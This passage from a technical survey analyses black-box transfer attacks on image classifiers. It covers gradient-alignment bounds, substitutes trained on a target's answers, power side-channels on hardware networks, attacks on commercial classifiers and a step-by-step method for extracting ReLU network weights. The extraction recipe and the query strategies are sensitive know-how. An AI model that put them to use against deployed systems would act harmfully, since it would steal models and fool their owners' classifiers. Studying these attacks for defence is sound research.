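R_black(ε) = R_white(ρε)

With ρ = 0.70, this becomes R_black(ε) = R_white(0.7ε). At ε = 0.10, the white-box attack reaches images with d up to 0.10, and the black-box attack reaches images with d up to 0.07. The attacks therefore differ only on images with d between 0.07 and 0.10.

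Suppose that the classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right, and that 540 of them have d below 0.07, 180 lie between 0.07 and 0.10, and 180 lie above 0.10. The white-box attack leaves 180 correct and the black-box attack leaves 360, which gives R values of 0.20 and 0.40. If 711 images lay below 0.07 and only nine lay between 0.07 and 0.10, the values would be 0.20 and 0.21, with the same substitute and the same ρ. A small gap in R is therefore weak evidence that the gradients are aligned, unless it persists across budgets. The black-box attacker needs 1/0.70 = 1.43 times the white-box budget to reach the same R, wherever the images lie.

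In a neural network, ρ varies from image to image, and its average doesn't determine R. Suppose the loss is nearly linear around each image, every image has d = 0.06, and ε is 0.10. If ρ is 0.70 everywhere, the black-box attack reaches 0.07 and succeeds on every image. If ρ is 1.0 on half the images and 0.4 on the rest, the average is still 0.70, but the attack reaches only 0.04 on the second half and fails there. Pixel limits are a further complication, because a step that would darken a black pixel has no effect.

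### When close parameters are enough

Let h = ĝ − g be the error in the substitute's gradient. Suppose that the input gradient varies smoothly with the parameters, so that for some constant K

‖h‖ ≤ K‖θ̂ − θ‖

Then ĝ lies within a distance ‖h‖ of g. If ‖h‖ is smaller than ‖g‖, the widest possible angle between the two has a sine of ‖h‖/‖g‖, and therefore

ρ ≥ √(1 − ‖h‖²/‖g‖²)

for an ℓ2 budget. An error a tenth as long as the gradient leaves ρ at 0.995 or above. Even an error half as long leaves it at 0.87 or above. As the parameters converge, h shrinks to zero and ρ rises to 1.

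For FGSM, the sign at pixel i can be wrong only if the error there is larger than |gᵢ|, the magnitude of the target's gradient. If the error is smaller than |gᵢ| at every pixel, all the signs agree and the two attacks produce the same image, even if the parameters differ.

The last step is to bound the gap in accuracy using the distance between images. If the white-box and black-box versions of an image are at most Δ apart, the target can label them differently only if its decision boundary passes between them, which puts the white-box version within Δ of the boundary. The gap in R is therefore at most the share of images whose white-box version is that close to the boundary, divided by A. The gap goes to zero as Δ does, unless some white-box versions lie exactly on the boundary.

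So close parameters are sufficient when K is finite and g is not too small. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, proved an inequality that supplies K, though for another purpose: they wanted to bound how much worse adversarial training works on new images than on training images. Their network has d layers with weight matrices W₁ to W_d. They measure each matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If uᵢ is the size of the change in layer i relative to Wᵢ, and no uᵢ is larger than 1/d, then

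‖h‖ ≤ e² P Σᵢ [uᵢ + ‖x‖ Pᵢ (u₁ + … + uᵢ)]

where Pᵢ is the product of the norms of the first i layers and P is the product for all d layers. The right-hand side goes to zero with the changes, as the argument requires.

The inequality is too loose to determine how close a substitute must be. For three layers with norm 1, an image of length 10 and a change of 0.1% in each layer, the bound on the gradient error is 0.47, although the gradient in such a network can't be longer than 1. If the norms are 2, the bound is 20 and the gradient can't be longer than 8, so the bound rules out nothing. Experiments are needed to find out whether a real substitute is close enough.

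### Where the guarantee fails

**Small gradients.** Farnia and colleagues assume that the target's gradient has length at least κ at and around every image. The two ℓ2 perturbations then differ by at most (2ε/κ)‖h‖, a bound that becomes useless as κ approaches zero. This is a concern for confident predictions because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability on the true label. The gradient is about a thousand times smaller at p = 0.9999 than at p = 0.9, so a parameter error that hardly matters at 0.9 may determine the direction of the attack at 0.9999.

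**Jumps in the activation function.** Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for a neuron with weighted input z. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. If z is 0.001 in the target and −0.001 in the substitute, the neuron contributes to the target's gradient but not to the substitute's. Farnia and colleagues' proof covers smooth activations such as tanh but not ReLU. For a given image, though, hardly any ReLU neuron has an input of exactly 0, so a small enough parameter change leaves every neuron on the same side of the jump and the gradient varies smoothly. How small the change must be depends on the image, so no single K works for all images.

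**Many steps.** After one step of PGD, the white-box and black-box images are already in slightly different places. In the next step the gradients differ because the models differ and also because the images do. Farnia and colleagues show that, over r steps of size α, the one-step bound grows by a factor of

1 + q + q² + … + qʳ⁻¹

Here q is 2α/κ times the fastest rate at which the target's gradient changes as the image moves. If q is 0.5, the factor never exceeds 2. If q is 1.5, it is 32 after seven steps and about 6,600 after twenty. By then the bound is uninformative, because two perturbations within the same ℓ2 budget can't be more than 2ε apart. Parameter closeness therefore guarantees less for PGD than for a single step. Transferred PGD can still be strong, since two paths can separate and both end at images that the target misclassifies.

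### Distant parameters, identical function

The parameters need not be close, because many different sets of parameters give the same function. Exchanging two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, reorders the parameters without changing the network's outputs. A layer of 50 neurons can be ordered in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways. In a ReLU network, one can also multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number c, which multiplies its output by c, and then divide its output weights by c to cancel the effect.

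Take a small network with the score

f(x) = 2 · ReLU(x₁) + 6 · ReLU(x₂)

and rescale the first neuron with c = 10:

f(x) = 0.2 · ReLU(10x₁) + 6 · ReLU(x₂)

The rescaled network gives the same score and gradient at every input, and the gradient is (2, 6) wherever both inputs are positive. Rescaling moves the parameters a distance of 9.2, more than the length of the original parameter vector (6.5), and a larger c would move them further. Any attack computed on the rescaled network is identical to the white-box attack, so the gap in R is zero.

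A shorter move can change the gradient's direction far more. Changing the second output weight from 6 to 0 moves the parameters a distance of only 6, but the gradient becomes (2, 0), whose cosine with (2, 6) is 0.32. Ranking these two substitutes by parameter distance would therefore put the worse one for the attack first.

Jagielski and colleagues use these symmetries to show that no attacker can recover a ReLU network's exact weights from its inputs and outputs alone. An attacker can at best find a network that computes the same function. This is enough for a transfer attack, because all networks that compute the same function give the same adversarial images. A large distance between two sets of weights is a poor predictor of transfer unless someone has first matched up the neurons and put them on a common scale.

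### Matching the loss around an image

Functional equivalence is more than an attacker needs. Suppose that the two models' losses differ by at most τ at every point near x, and that neither model's gradient changes by more than β per unit of distance. A standard result in calculus then gives

‖ĝ − g‖ ≤ 2√(βτ)

If the gradients differed by more than this, the difference between the losses would exceed τ within a short distance, before the curvature could offset the difference in gradients. With β = 1 and τ = 0.01, the gradients differ by at most 0.2, so if ‖g‖ is 1, the cosine between them is at least 0.98. The models need to agree only within a distance √(τ/β) of the image, which is 0.1 here.

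This is a weaker condition than close parameters, and a substitute with entirely different layers can meet it. It is still stricter than high fidelity on test images, because it concerns the loss, which depends on the model's confidence as well as its label, and because it covers a whole neighbourhood of each image. An attacker who wants to meet it has reason to query the target near each image as well as on the image itself, as Papernot and colleagues' procedure does.

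### Variance of the substitute's loss

Gradient alignment at x describes the start of an attack. To cover the rest of the path, Demontis and colleagues add a measure of how stable the substitute's loss is. They imagine training the substitute many times, each time on a new sample from the same source of data, and take the variance of its loss at a given point:

V = E[L(θ̂, x, y)²] − (E[L(θ̂, x, y)])²

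where E is the average over the training samples. If three such substitutes give losses of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 at one image, V is 0.007. If they give 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5, the average is the same but V is 1.5.

An attacker maximises the loss of one substitute. When V is high, the peaks of that loss depend partly on which sample the substitute was trained on, and an image at such a peak may have no effect on the target. Demontis and colleagues expect simpler, more regularised models to have lower variance and so make better substitutes. They warn against comparing V across learning algorithms.

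The attacker can estimate V without the target, which makes it more practical than alignment. But this limits its use, because a family of substitutes can be very stable while all their gradients point the wrong way. V also assumes that the substitute is a fresh draw from the same source of data. A substitute trained on the target's outputs violates this assumption, because its labels also carry information about chance effects in the target's training.

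### Bounds from gradient similarity and smoothness

*TRS* (Yang et al., 2021) derives bounds on the probability that an attack transfers, meaning that both models classify the clean image correctly and the attack succeeds on both. The bounds depend on gradient similarity and on smoothness, measured by β, the maximum rate at which a model's input gradient can change.

When a targeted attack always succeeds on the substitute, their lower bound becomes

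Pr(transfer) ≥ 1 − (e_s + e_t) − (ε + c_s)/(ε + c_t) − [ε/(ε + c_t)] √(2 − 2S)

Here e_s and e_t are the clean error rates of the substitute and the target, and S is the lowest cosine between their gradients at any input. The constants c_s and c_t depend on each model's own losses, gradient sizes and smoothness. The last term is the only one that compares the two models' gradients. It is zero when the gradients are parallel everywhere and grows as they diverge, so better alignment raises the bound.

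The bound guarantees nothing even when the substitute is an exact copy of the target. In that case, S is 1 and the last term disappears. But c_s is a maximum over inputs and c_t is a minimum of a similar expression, so c_s is at least as large as c_t when the models are identical. The fraction (ε + c_s)/(ε + c_t) is then at least 1, which makes the bound zero or negative. The theorem still shows the direction of alignment's effect.

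The upper bound is more informative about what alignment can't do. Yang and colleagues prove that

Pr(transfer) ≤ (l_s + l_t) / [ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S̄)/2)) − βε²]

as long as the denominator is positive. Here l_s and l_t are the two models' average losses on clean images, ℓ_min is the smallest loss either model has on the attacker's chosen label, B is the largest gradient length and S̄ is the highest cosine. The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. It appears because the best direction for attacking two models at once lies midway between their gradients. If they are at right angles, this direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them, so one perturbation can still do considerable damage to both. Between right angles and perfect alignment, the factor in brackets only rises from 1.71 to 2.

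Gradients at right angles therefore don't rule out transfer. Yang and colleagues add that, if the models are not smooth, two decision boundaries can run arbitrarily close together while the gradients are at right angles almost everywhere. A finely jagged boundary alongside a straight one would be an example. Smoothness excludes such cases, and the upper and lower bounds move closer together as β falls. However, a ReLU network has no finite β, so the theorems don't strictly apply to it.

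Later versions of this theory separate what the attacker controls from what the defender controls. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) gives the substitute and the target their own smoothness and gradient size in the upper bound. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) replace β with the curvature of the loss at actual data points, which they can measure. They use this curvature to explain why adversarially training the substitute with a small budget makes transfer attacks stronger, while a large budget makes them weaker.

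Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. As the training budget grows, the substitute becomes smoother, which helps transfer, but its gradients become less similar to those of an ordinarily trained target, which hurts it. They suggest that the gradients diverge because the perturbed training images lie outside the normal range of the data. If they are right, a substitute smoother than the target may attack it better than an ordinarily trained one, so the substitute most similar to the target is not always the best.

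### Bounds from 2025

Two newer results replace the cosine with a direct comparison of losses. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* treats the substitutes and the possible targets as random draws from two distributions of models. Its loss is low when the attack succeeds. In the simplest version, where the loss runs from 0 to 1, the theorem has the form

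failure on targets ≤ failure on substitutes + sharpness + D + sampling term

Sharpness is the most that failure on the substitutes can increase when the attacked image changes slightly. D is the largest difference between the average loss on targets and on substitutes, among images within the budget that already fool the substitutes. If the average failure on the substitutes is 0.05 and D is 0.20, the average failure on the targets is at most 0.25 plus the other two terms.

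Those other terms can't be ignored. The sampling term covers the chance that the attacker's few substitutes are unrepresentative, and it grows with the number of pixels. For ten substitutes, 784 pixels and a nudge as large as the budget, it is more than 4, where 1 means total failure. A larger nudge reduces it but increases sharpness. The theorem therefore gives no useful numerical guarantee at this scale, though it does identify quantities that an attacker might try to reduce.

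*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) also uses flatness around the attacked image and a limit on the difference between the substitute's and the target's losses, but it considers that difference only within a small ball around the image. It attributes better transfer to flatness. However, flatness depends only on the substitute's loss, and it protects the attack against small differences between the models, not large ones. An attacker without access to the target can't measure the difference in losses. *Seeking Flat Minima* proposes using substitutes with varied weaknesses, in the hope that the target's weaknesses fall within their range.

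The paper proves that D can't exceed a standard measure of the distance between the target's and the substitute's parameter distributions. D must therefore be small when the distributions nearly coincide, but a small D doesn't imply that they are close. For example, if the substitute is the target with one ReLU neuron rescaled tenfold, the distributions don't overlap, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum, while D is zero.

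## Experiments with substitutes trained on the target's answers

In theory, an attack that uses a substitute can be as strong as one that uses the target's own gradients, even if the substitute's weights are far from the target's. Experiments can show whether ordinary training produces such substitutes. Using small digit classifiers, Li and Merkel trained a series of substitutes for the same target, each on more of the target's answers, and measured the attack's strength and the distance between the substitute's weights and the target's. As the training sets grew, the black-box attack came closer to the white-box attack in strength, while the substitutes' weights moved further from the target's.

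### Binary networks on handwritten digits

The targets and substitutes each had 784 inputs (one per MNIST pixel), a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, and ten outputs giving a probability for each digit. Each network had 79,400 weights, not counting biases, and 78,400 of them led into the hidden layer. The hidden neurons were binary, so each output 1 if its weighted input was zero or more and 0 otherwise. Li and Merkel were interested in networks built into hardware, where binary neurons need fewer transistors than ordinary ones. They trained the targets on all 60,000 MNIST training images, and the targets classified about 90% of the test images correctly.

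A step from 0 to 1 is flat on both sides and has no slope at the jump, so it gives backpropagation no useful gradient. Li and Merkel therefore trained the networks as if each neuron followed a logistic sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. FGSM also needs gradients, so the white-box attack must have relied on approximate ones too.

Li and Merkel trained each substitute on between 1 and 60,000 of the target's training images, using the target's answers as labels. Each run had a new target and one substitute for each training-set size, and all the substitutes started from the same initial weights. They averaged the results of 50 runs, each with different initial weights, and then compared the white-box and black-box FGSM attacks for every substitute.

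### A power signal as extra information

In a second version of the experiment, the attacker also knew the total power drawn by the target's hidden layer, but not the power drawn by each neuron. When a neuron's output changes from 0 to 1, the circuit draws current to charge the wire that carries the signal. If all the hidden neurons have the same capacitance, voltage and clock frequency, the power they draw when one image follows another depends only on how many of them switch on. Li and Merkel simulated the power consumption instead of measuring real hardware, and assumed that the attacker could separate the hidden layer's share from the rest of the chip's.

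Let π′ be the list of hidden outputs for the previous image and π the list for the current one. The number of neurons that switch on is

P = (π − π′) · π

Suppose there are four neurons, with π′ = (1, 0, 0, 1) and π = (1, 1, 1, 0). The difference π − π′ is (0, 1, 1, −1), and its dot product with π is 2 because the second and third neurons have switched on. The formula doesn't count the fourth neuron, which has switched off.

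To use this signal, two copies of the substitute with shared weights process two successive images, and the attacker trains them to minimise

loss = CE(previous image) + CE(current image) + β(P − P̂)²

Here CE is the cross-entropy between the substitute's output and the target's answer, and P̂ is the number of the substitute's neurons that switch on. With β = 0 the substitute learns from the answers alone, and with β = 1 it must also match the target's switching.

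### A narrowing gap and a growing distance

Li and Merkel report that the black-box R "asymptotically approaches" the white-box R at every ε. They must mean that the gap narrows as the substitute trains on more of the target's answers, because ε is fixed within each comparison and, apart from the power term, the number of training images is the only other thing they varied.

Their transferability results agree with this, since substitutes trained on more images produced attacks that transferred more often. Li (2021), in a master's thesis on the same work, found that this improvement was linear at low attack strengths. The low strengths matter most here, because a very large ε closes the gap whatever the substitute has learned. Most of the values that Li and Merkel tested were between 0.1 and 1, so a good part of their range is uninformative. They also give no figure for the gap that remained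 at 60,000 images, and "asymptotically" describes only a trend toward equality.

The mean squared error (MSE) between the substitute's weights and the target's grew linearly with the number of training images. Without power data, it reached 0.13 at 60,000 images. Li adds that the angle between the two weight vectors stayed near 90 degrees regardless of the training-set size.

With 60,000 images, power data reduced the MSE from 0.13 to about 0.087, a drop of 33%. Li and Merkel call this a 30% improvement in the fidelity of extraction, using "fidelity" to mean similar weights rather than matching labels. Because the MSE is a squared quantity, the distance between the weights fell by only 18%.

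The power data didn't help the attacker. Transferability stayed about the same and sometimes fell. At ε = 0.01 and 0.05, the black-box R was higher with the power data than without it, so the attack was slightly weaker.

### Testing the explanations

Li and Merkel attribute the remaining gap in R to differences in weights, which produce different gradients and therefore different perturbations. This can explain why there is a gap at any one training-set size, but not why the gap shrinks. The substitutes trained on 60,000 images had weights furthest from the target's, yet their attacks came closest in strength to the white-box attacks.

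A better explanation for the growing distance is that many different sets of weights solve MNIST. Li and Merkel compare training the two networks to two random walks from the same starting point. The expected squared distance between independent random walks grows in proportion to the number of steps, which fits the linear rise in MSE if more images mean more training steps. The comparison applies only to the weights, because training pushes the substitute's outputs towards the target's answers.

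The right angle in Li's thesis suggests something simpler still. When two weight vectors are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖θ̂ − θ‖² = ‖θ̂‖² + ‖θ‖²

The target's weights stay fixed while the attacker trains the substitutes, so the distance can grow just because a substitute's weight vector gets longer, which is common in training. By this measure, a substitute with every weight set to zero would be closer to the target than any of the trained ones, although it would give every image the same output and have no useful gradient.

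The length of the weights means even less in a binary network than in a ReLU network. A binary neuron's output depends only on whether its weighted input is at least zero, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by any positive number leaves its output unchanged, without adjusting any other weights. Nearly all of the 79,400 weights lead into binary neurons. Much of the measured distance may therefore have had no effect on what the networks computed, though it could still have changed the approximate gradients, which depend on the size of the weighted input.

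The same argument may explain the result with power data. Li and Merkel suggest that the power term restrained the updates to the weights, which would make the substitute's weight vector shorter. Suppose the two weight vectors were equally long without power data, so that each contributed 0.065 to the MSE of 0.13. If they stayed at right angles with power data, the fall in MSE to 0.087 would mean the substitute's contribution had dropped to 0.022. Its weight vector would then be 42% shorter but no better aligned with the target's. This is a conjecture, and measuring the angle between the two vectors with power data would settle it.

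To explain why power data didn't improve transfer, Li and Merkel note that the power part of the loss often got stuck in a local minimum. They attribute this to the number of switching patterns that produce the same total. For example, there are about 17 trillion ways for ten of 100 neurons to switch on. The total is also the same whatever order the neurons are in, so it doesn't show which of the substitute's neurons should correspond to which of the target's.

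Their explanation for the higher black-box R is less convincing. They take it to mean that the networks are more resistant to adversarial examples, probably because the power term unintentionally regularised the substitute. But the target wasn't trained with the power term, so its resistance can't have changed. R rose because the substitute had become slightly worse at attacking the target. Regularisation alone is a doubtful cause, because Demontis and colleagues expect more regularised models to make better substitutes.

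The power experiment comes closest in the study to testing weight distance directly. The number of training images stayed the same, the distance fell, and the attack didn't improve. The test is imperfect because the power term may also have changed the substitute in other ways, and because it compares the weights without first matching the neurons.

### More answers or more data

The main strength of this design is that the target, the architecture, the test images and the attack all stay the same within a run, so a change in the black-box R must come from the substitute's training. Averaging over fifty runs also removes much of the random variation between starting points.

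However, training on more images makes the substitute better at classifying digits as well as at imitating the target. The target is right about 90% of the time, so most of its labels are the true labels. A substitute trained on the same images with the true labels might have attacked almost as well. Without that control, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the target's answers. The overlap in training data also complicates the result, because at 60,000 images the substitute has seen everything the target trained on.

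Li and Merkel also did not measure gradient alignment. Their setting was easy for the attacker, who knew the layout of a network with one small hidden layer and took only one gradient step. A substitute that is good enough for FGSM may leave a larger gap between white-box and black-box attacks with PGD.

### Single-layer networks, where the weights can converge

A network without a hidden layer has no hidden neurons to reorder or rescale. If its outputs are linear, ŷ = Wu, only one weight matrix W gives the right output for every input u. Merkel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks on Single-Layer NVM Crossbar-Based Neural Networks*, studied attacks on networks of this kind. A crossbar is a grid of memory devices that store each weight as an electrical conductance and multiply inputs by weights as current flows through them.

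An attacker who sees the raw outputs can solve for W. On MNIST, the matrix has 10 × 784 = 7,840 weights, and each query gives ten linear equations, each in 784 of the weights. After 784 linearly independent queries, the attacker has 7,840 equations and can solve for W exactly. The substitute then has the same gradient as the target at every input, so the white-box and black-box values of R are equal.

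Power data can help an attacker who has made fewer queries. The total current through the crossbar depends on the sum of the absolute weights attached to each input. In a network with two inputs, one output and weights (2, −1), a query with both inputs set to 1 returns 1, so the attacker learns only that the weights add up to 1. Infinitely many other pairs also satisfy this, such as (0.5, 0.5). From the current, the attacker learns that the absolute weights add up to 3, which leaves only (2, −1) and (−1, 2). A second query, with the first input at 1 and the other at 0, returns 2, so the weights must be (2, −1). The power data no longer helps after this query, because the two outputs are enough to determine the weights.

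In simulations, Merkel trained substitutes on inputs from the target's training set, using a loss that combined output and power errors. He measured the target's accuracy on FGSM images with ε = 0.1, averaged over ten runs. On MNIST with raw outputs, power data increased the drop in accuracy by up to about 20%. The benefit was greatest at moderate numbers of queries and fell sharply beyond 784 queries, where the accuracy curves also flattened.

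Those curves may not exactly match a white-box curve. Some pixels near the edge are black in every MNIST training image, so an attacker who queries with these images learns nothing about those pixels' weights. The weights don't matter for clean digits, but they do matter under FGSM, which shifts every pixel. An attacker who can choose any input can learn them by turning on one pixel at a time.

An attacker who sees only the winning label can't solve the equations this way, because the label doesn't give the value of any output. Power data still helped such an attacker on MNIST, but less. Merkel explains that using labels instead of outputs amounts to adding noise to the substitute's training data.

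On CIFAR-10 the gains reached only about 6%, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. Merkel suggests that a single layer is too inaccurate on these photographs, or that the data are too complex. Another possible reason is that the power data gave much less information about which pixels mattered in a given photograph. In his measurements, the summed absolute weights at a pixel had a correlation of 0.70 with the size of the loss gradient there for individual MNIST images, but only 0.26 for CIFAR-10 images.

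Power data helped the attack here but not in the binary networks, although it brought the substitute's weights closer to the target's in both cases. When there is no hidden layer, bringing the weights closer also brings the substitute's function closer to the target's, which improves its gradients. In networks with a hidden layer, the weights can move closer for reasons unrelated to the function.

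### Substitutes for commercial classifiers

Attackers rarely know a real target's architecture, so researchers usually measure their effort by the number of queries they make. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a 2025 evaluation of model stealing, treats the query budget as the main characteristic of an attacker's capabilities. The idea of using those queries to train a substitute goes back to Papernot and colleagues, who tested it in 2016 on classifiers hosted by three companies.

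The first company was MetaMind, whose service trained a digit classifier on 50,000 MNIST images and returned only labels. The classifier was 94.97% accurate on clean images that MetaMind had set aside. Papernot and colleagues trained one substitute starting from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds of adding new inputs, the substitutes were only 81.20% and 67.00% accurate. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% and 78.72% of the FGSM images computed on them with ε = 0.3. Dividing its accuracy on these images by 94.97% gives an R of about 0.17 for the first substitute and 0.22 for the second.

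Nobody outside MetaMind had the parameters, so there was no white-box attack for comparison. A budget of 0.3 is also large for MNIST. As ε increased, the classifier labelled most of the attacked digits as 4 or 8, which suggests that general distortion caused some of the misclassifications.

Papernot and colleagues varied the number of queries against classifiers from Amazon and Google, whose clean accuracies were about 92%. They used two kinds of substitute, a neural network and a logistic regression, which is a simpler model with no hidden layer. A refined version of the procedure alternated the direction in which it shifted the inputs and kept only a random sample of them, which saved queries. Dividing the accuracy under attack by the clean accuracy gives these values of R at ε = 0.3:

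| Target | Substitute | 800 queries | 2,000 queries (refined) | 6,400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Neural network | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Google | Neural network | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Google | Logistic regression | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The neural-network substitutes improved a great deal with more queries. The logistic regression substitute was already close to its best against Amazon after 800 queries. Amazon's documentation indicated that its classifier was also a logistic regression, which would explain why this substitute needed far fewer queries. Against Google, 2,000 well-chosen queries produced a stronger attack than 6,400 ordinary ones, so the choice of inputs can matter more than their number.

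### Accuracy as a guide to attack strength

Papernot and colleagues concluded from three substitutes for a traffic-sign classifier that a substitute's accuracy does not correlate strongly with how well its attacks transfer. Attacks from the least accurate substitute, at 60.12%, transferred at least as well as attacks from the other two, both at 71.42%.

In their own MNIST results, however, attacks made with more accurate substitutes tended to transfer better. They trained nine substitutes with different architectures for one target and attacked it with ε = 0.4. The target misclassified 75.74% of the adversarial examples made with the most accurate substitute (82.81% accuracy) and 43.48% of those made with a substitute that had 71.25% accuracy. Across all nine, the correlation between accuracy and transfer is 0.88. The most accurate substitute shared the target's architecture, but the correlation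 is still 0.81 without it. Nine models are a small sample, and architecture may influence both accuracy and transfer.

Other tests in the same study show that an attack's strength can change greatly while the substitute's accuracy barely changes. Changing λ, the size of the shift that creates new training inputs, altered the substitute's accuracy by no more than 3%. Yet raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced the misclassification rate at ε = 0.25 from 22.35% to 10.82%. At ε = 0.5 the difference was small, with rates of 85.22% and 82.07%. Extra rounds of training also mattered more at small budgets. They improved transfer by 3% to 9% at budgets up to 0.3 and made it very slightly worse at 0.4 and above. Testing only at a large budget would therefore have hidden most of the effect of the substitute's training.

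*Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), a study of model stealing that measured transferability alongside accuracy and fidelity, argues that researchers need to agree on an upper limit for perturbations before they can compare transferability scores. Without a shared limit, researchers can't combine results from different studies into a single curve of attack strength against queries.

### Larger networks and richer answers

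Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, give such a curve for deeper networks and a smaller perturbation budget, 8/255. Their attacker has no real images, so it uses an image generator to produce 200,000 synthetic ones from prompts that name the classes. The substitute first learns to classify these images without the target's answers. The attacker then submits some of them to the target and trains the substitute further on the answers.

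On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of queries from 10,000 to 200,000 raised the success rate of the basic iterative method (essentially PGD without a random start) from 68.79% to 99.32%. If the success rate counts only images that the target first classified correctly, R fell from about 0.31 to less than 0.01. A white-box attack on the same images could then lower R by less than 0.01 more, so the two attacks were practically equal in strength. Over the same range of queries, the substitute's accuracy rose only from 84.22% to 87.8%.

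The kind of answer the target returned mattered as much as the number of queries. At 150,000 queries, the iterative attack succeeded 70.79% of the time when the target returned only labels and 98.68% of the time when it returned probabilities or similar scores. The 99.32% success rate at 200,000 queries is close to the second figure, so that series probably also used probabilities or similar scores. The higher success rate with probabilities fits the theory, since they carry information about the target's loss as well as its decisions.

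FGSM showed almost none of this improvement. Its success rate was 63.54% with labels and 63.95% with the richer answers. Its single long step may be too crude to do much better at this budget, however good the substitute is. An experiment that uses only FGSM, as Li and Merkel's did, may therefore miss real improvements in a substitute. When the success rate stops rising, comparing R with its white-box value helps avoid mistaking a limit of the attack for a limit of the substitute.

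Shi and colleagues report a positive correlation between the substitute's accuracy and its attack success as queries increase. But during the first stage of training, before the substitute had seen any of the target's answers, attack success rose for about five passes through the synthetic images and then gradually declined, while accuracy kept rising. They recommend stopping this stage early to get a stronger attack.

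They also assume, without measuring it, that training on realistic synthetic images brings the substitute's parameters close to the target's, and use this to explain why the substitute then needs few queries. Their default substitute is an 18-layer network called ResNet-18, and none of their targets has that architecture, so closeness between their parameters has no clear meaning. The attack still succeeded with those pairs.

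## Recovered weights and modified copies of a known model

Apart from Merkel's single-layer networks, the substitutes so far had weights that were far from the target's or did not correspond to them at all. Some attackers have the target's weights or similar ones. They may have calculated the weights from the target's outputs, downloaded the public model from which a developer made the target, or obtained the right weights but run them on different hardware. If close parameters make a black-box attack as strong as a white-box one, these attackers should do best.

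### Solving for the weights of a small network

Jagielski and colleagues calculated the weights of ReLU networks with one hidden layer instead of training a copy. Such a network is piecewise linear. As an input moves along a straight line, each raw output score (logit) changes at a constant rate until a hidden neuron switches on or off, and then the slope changes. The attacker uses these bends:

1. The attacker queries the target along a random line and searches for bends. If a stretch contains exactly one, the straight segments at its two ends meet there, so a handful of queries locates it to more than 20 bits of precision. A query at the predicted point checks that the stretch contains no other bend.
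2. At each bend, the attacker measures how much the slope changes in the direction of each pixel. The other neurons contribute the same slope on both sides, so the change comes only from the neuron that switched. It gives that neuron's incoming weights up to a common factor.
3. The attacker works out on which side of the bend the neuron is active. Starting where every hidden neuron's input is zero, the attacker raises and then lowers the input of one neuron alone. Only the change that switches the neuron on affects the output.
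4. The scores are linear in the weights that remain, so the attacker solves for them by least squares.

Suppose a neuron's input is 2x₁ − 6x₂ + 1 and its outgoing weight is 0.5. When the neuron switches, the slope of the score changes by 1 along the first pixel and by 3 along the second, ignoring signs. If both pixels rise together, the slope changes by 2. It would change by 4 if the two weights had the same sign, so their signs are opposite and their ratio is 1 to −3. A bend at (0.1, 0.2) means that 0.1 − 0.6 + b = 0, so the bias b is 0.5. The attacker has recovered x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5, which is half the original input, and an outgoing weight of 1 instead of 0.5 gives the same function.

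The method requires the attacker to see the logits as 64-bit numbers, choose any input, and know the architecture, which must have fewer hidden neurons than input dimensions. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that hiding or perturbing the logits defeats it.

On MNIST, about 150,000 queries recovered a network of 12,500 parameters, and the copy gave the target's label on every test image. With 100,000 parameters and 1.2 million queries, fidelity was 99.98%. Larger networks were harder to recover because about one slope estimate in 10,000 was wrong, and a wrong weight also makes the neuron's bias wrong. To correct these errors, Jagielski and colleagues kept the recovered first-layer weights and trained only the output layer and an adjustment to the first layer's biases. In one network with 128 hidden neurons, this raised fidelity from 80% to 99.75%.

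They then ran 20 steps of PGD on the extracted networks, with ε = 0.1 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. The resulting adversarial examples fooled the target 100% of the time, even for a network of 400,000 parameters whose copy had a fidelity of 99.31%. This is a transfer rate, not a comparison of R with its white-box value. But the copy computes almost the same function as the target, so PGD should fool the copy about as often as a white-box attack fools the target, and the two values of R should be nearly equal.

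### Deeper networks

In a deeper network, the attacker can't set a later neuron's inputs directly or easily tell which layer a bend belongs to, and errors in one layer carry over into the next. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov began to solve these problems in 2020. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2020 work recovered 100,480 parameters from a network with one hidden layer, using about 3 million queries, but that its largest network with two or three hidden layers had only 4,020 parameters. Finding each neuron's active side meant trying every combination of signs in a layer, and the number of combinations doubles with each added neuron.

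In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a way to determine the signs in polynomial time. They reported success on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters, but Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that the experiment assumed the attacker had already recovered everything except the signs. Foerster and colleagues combined weight recovery with sign recovery and found that recovering the weights had become the bottleneck. They extracted an MNIST network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes.

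Liu and colleagues give two reasons why earlier attempts failed beyond the third layer. In deep layers, the bends the attacker had collected often gave too few independent equations to determine a neuron's weights, and the method sometimes misclassified a later layer's neuron as part of the layer under attack. After correcting both problems, they extracted whole networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, again from raw 64-bit outputs. The layer sizes imply about 6,800 parameters for the MNIST network and 25,000 for the CIFAR-10 one. The relative error in the output was at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space. For a transfer attack, it matters most whether the test images and their surroundings lie in that 73%.

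### Recovery from labels alone

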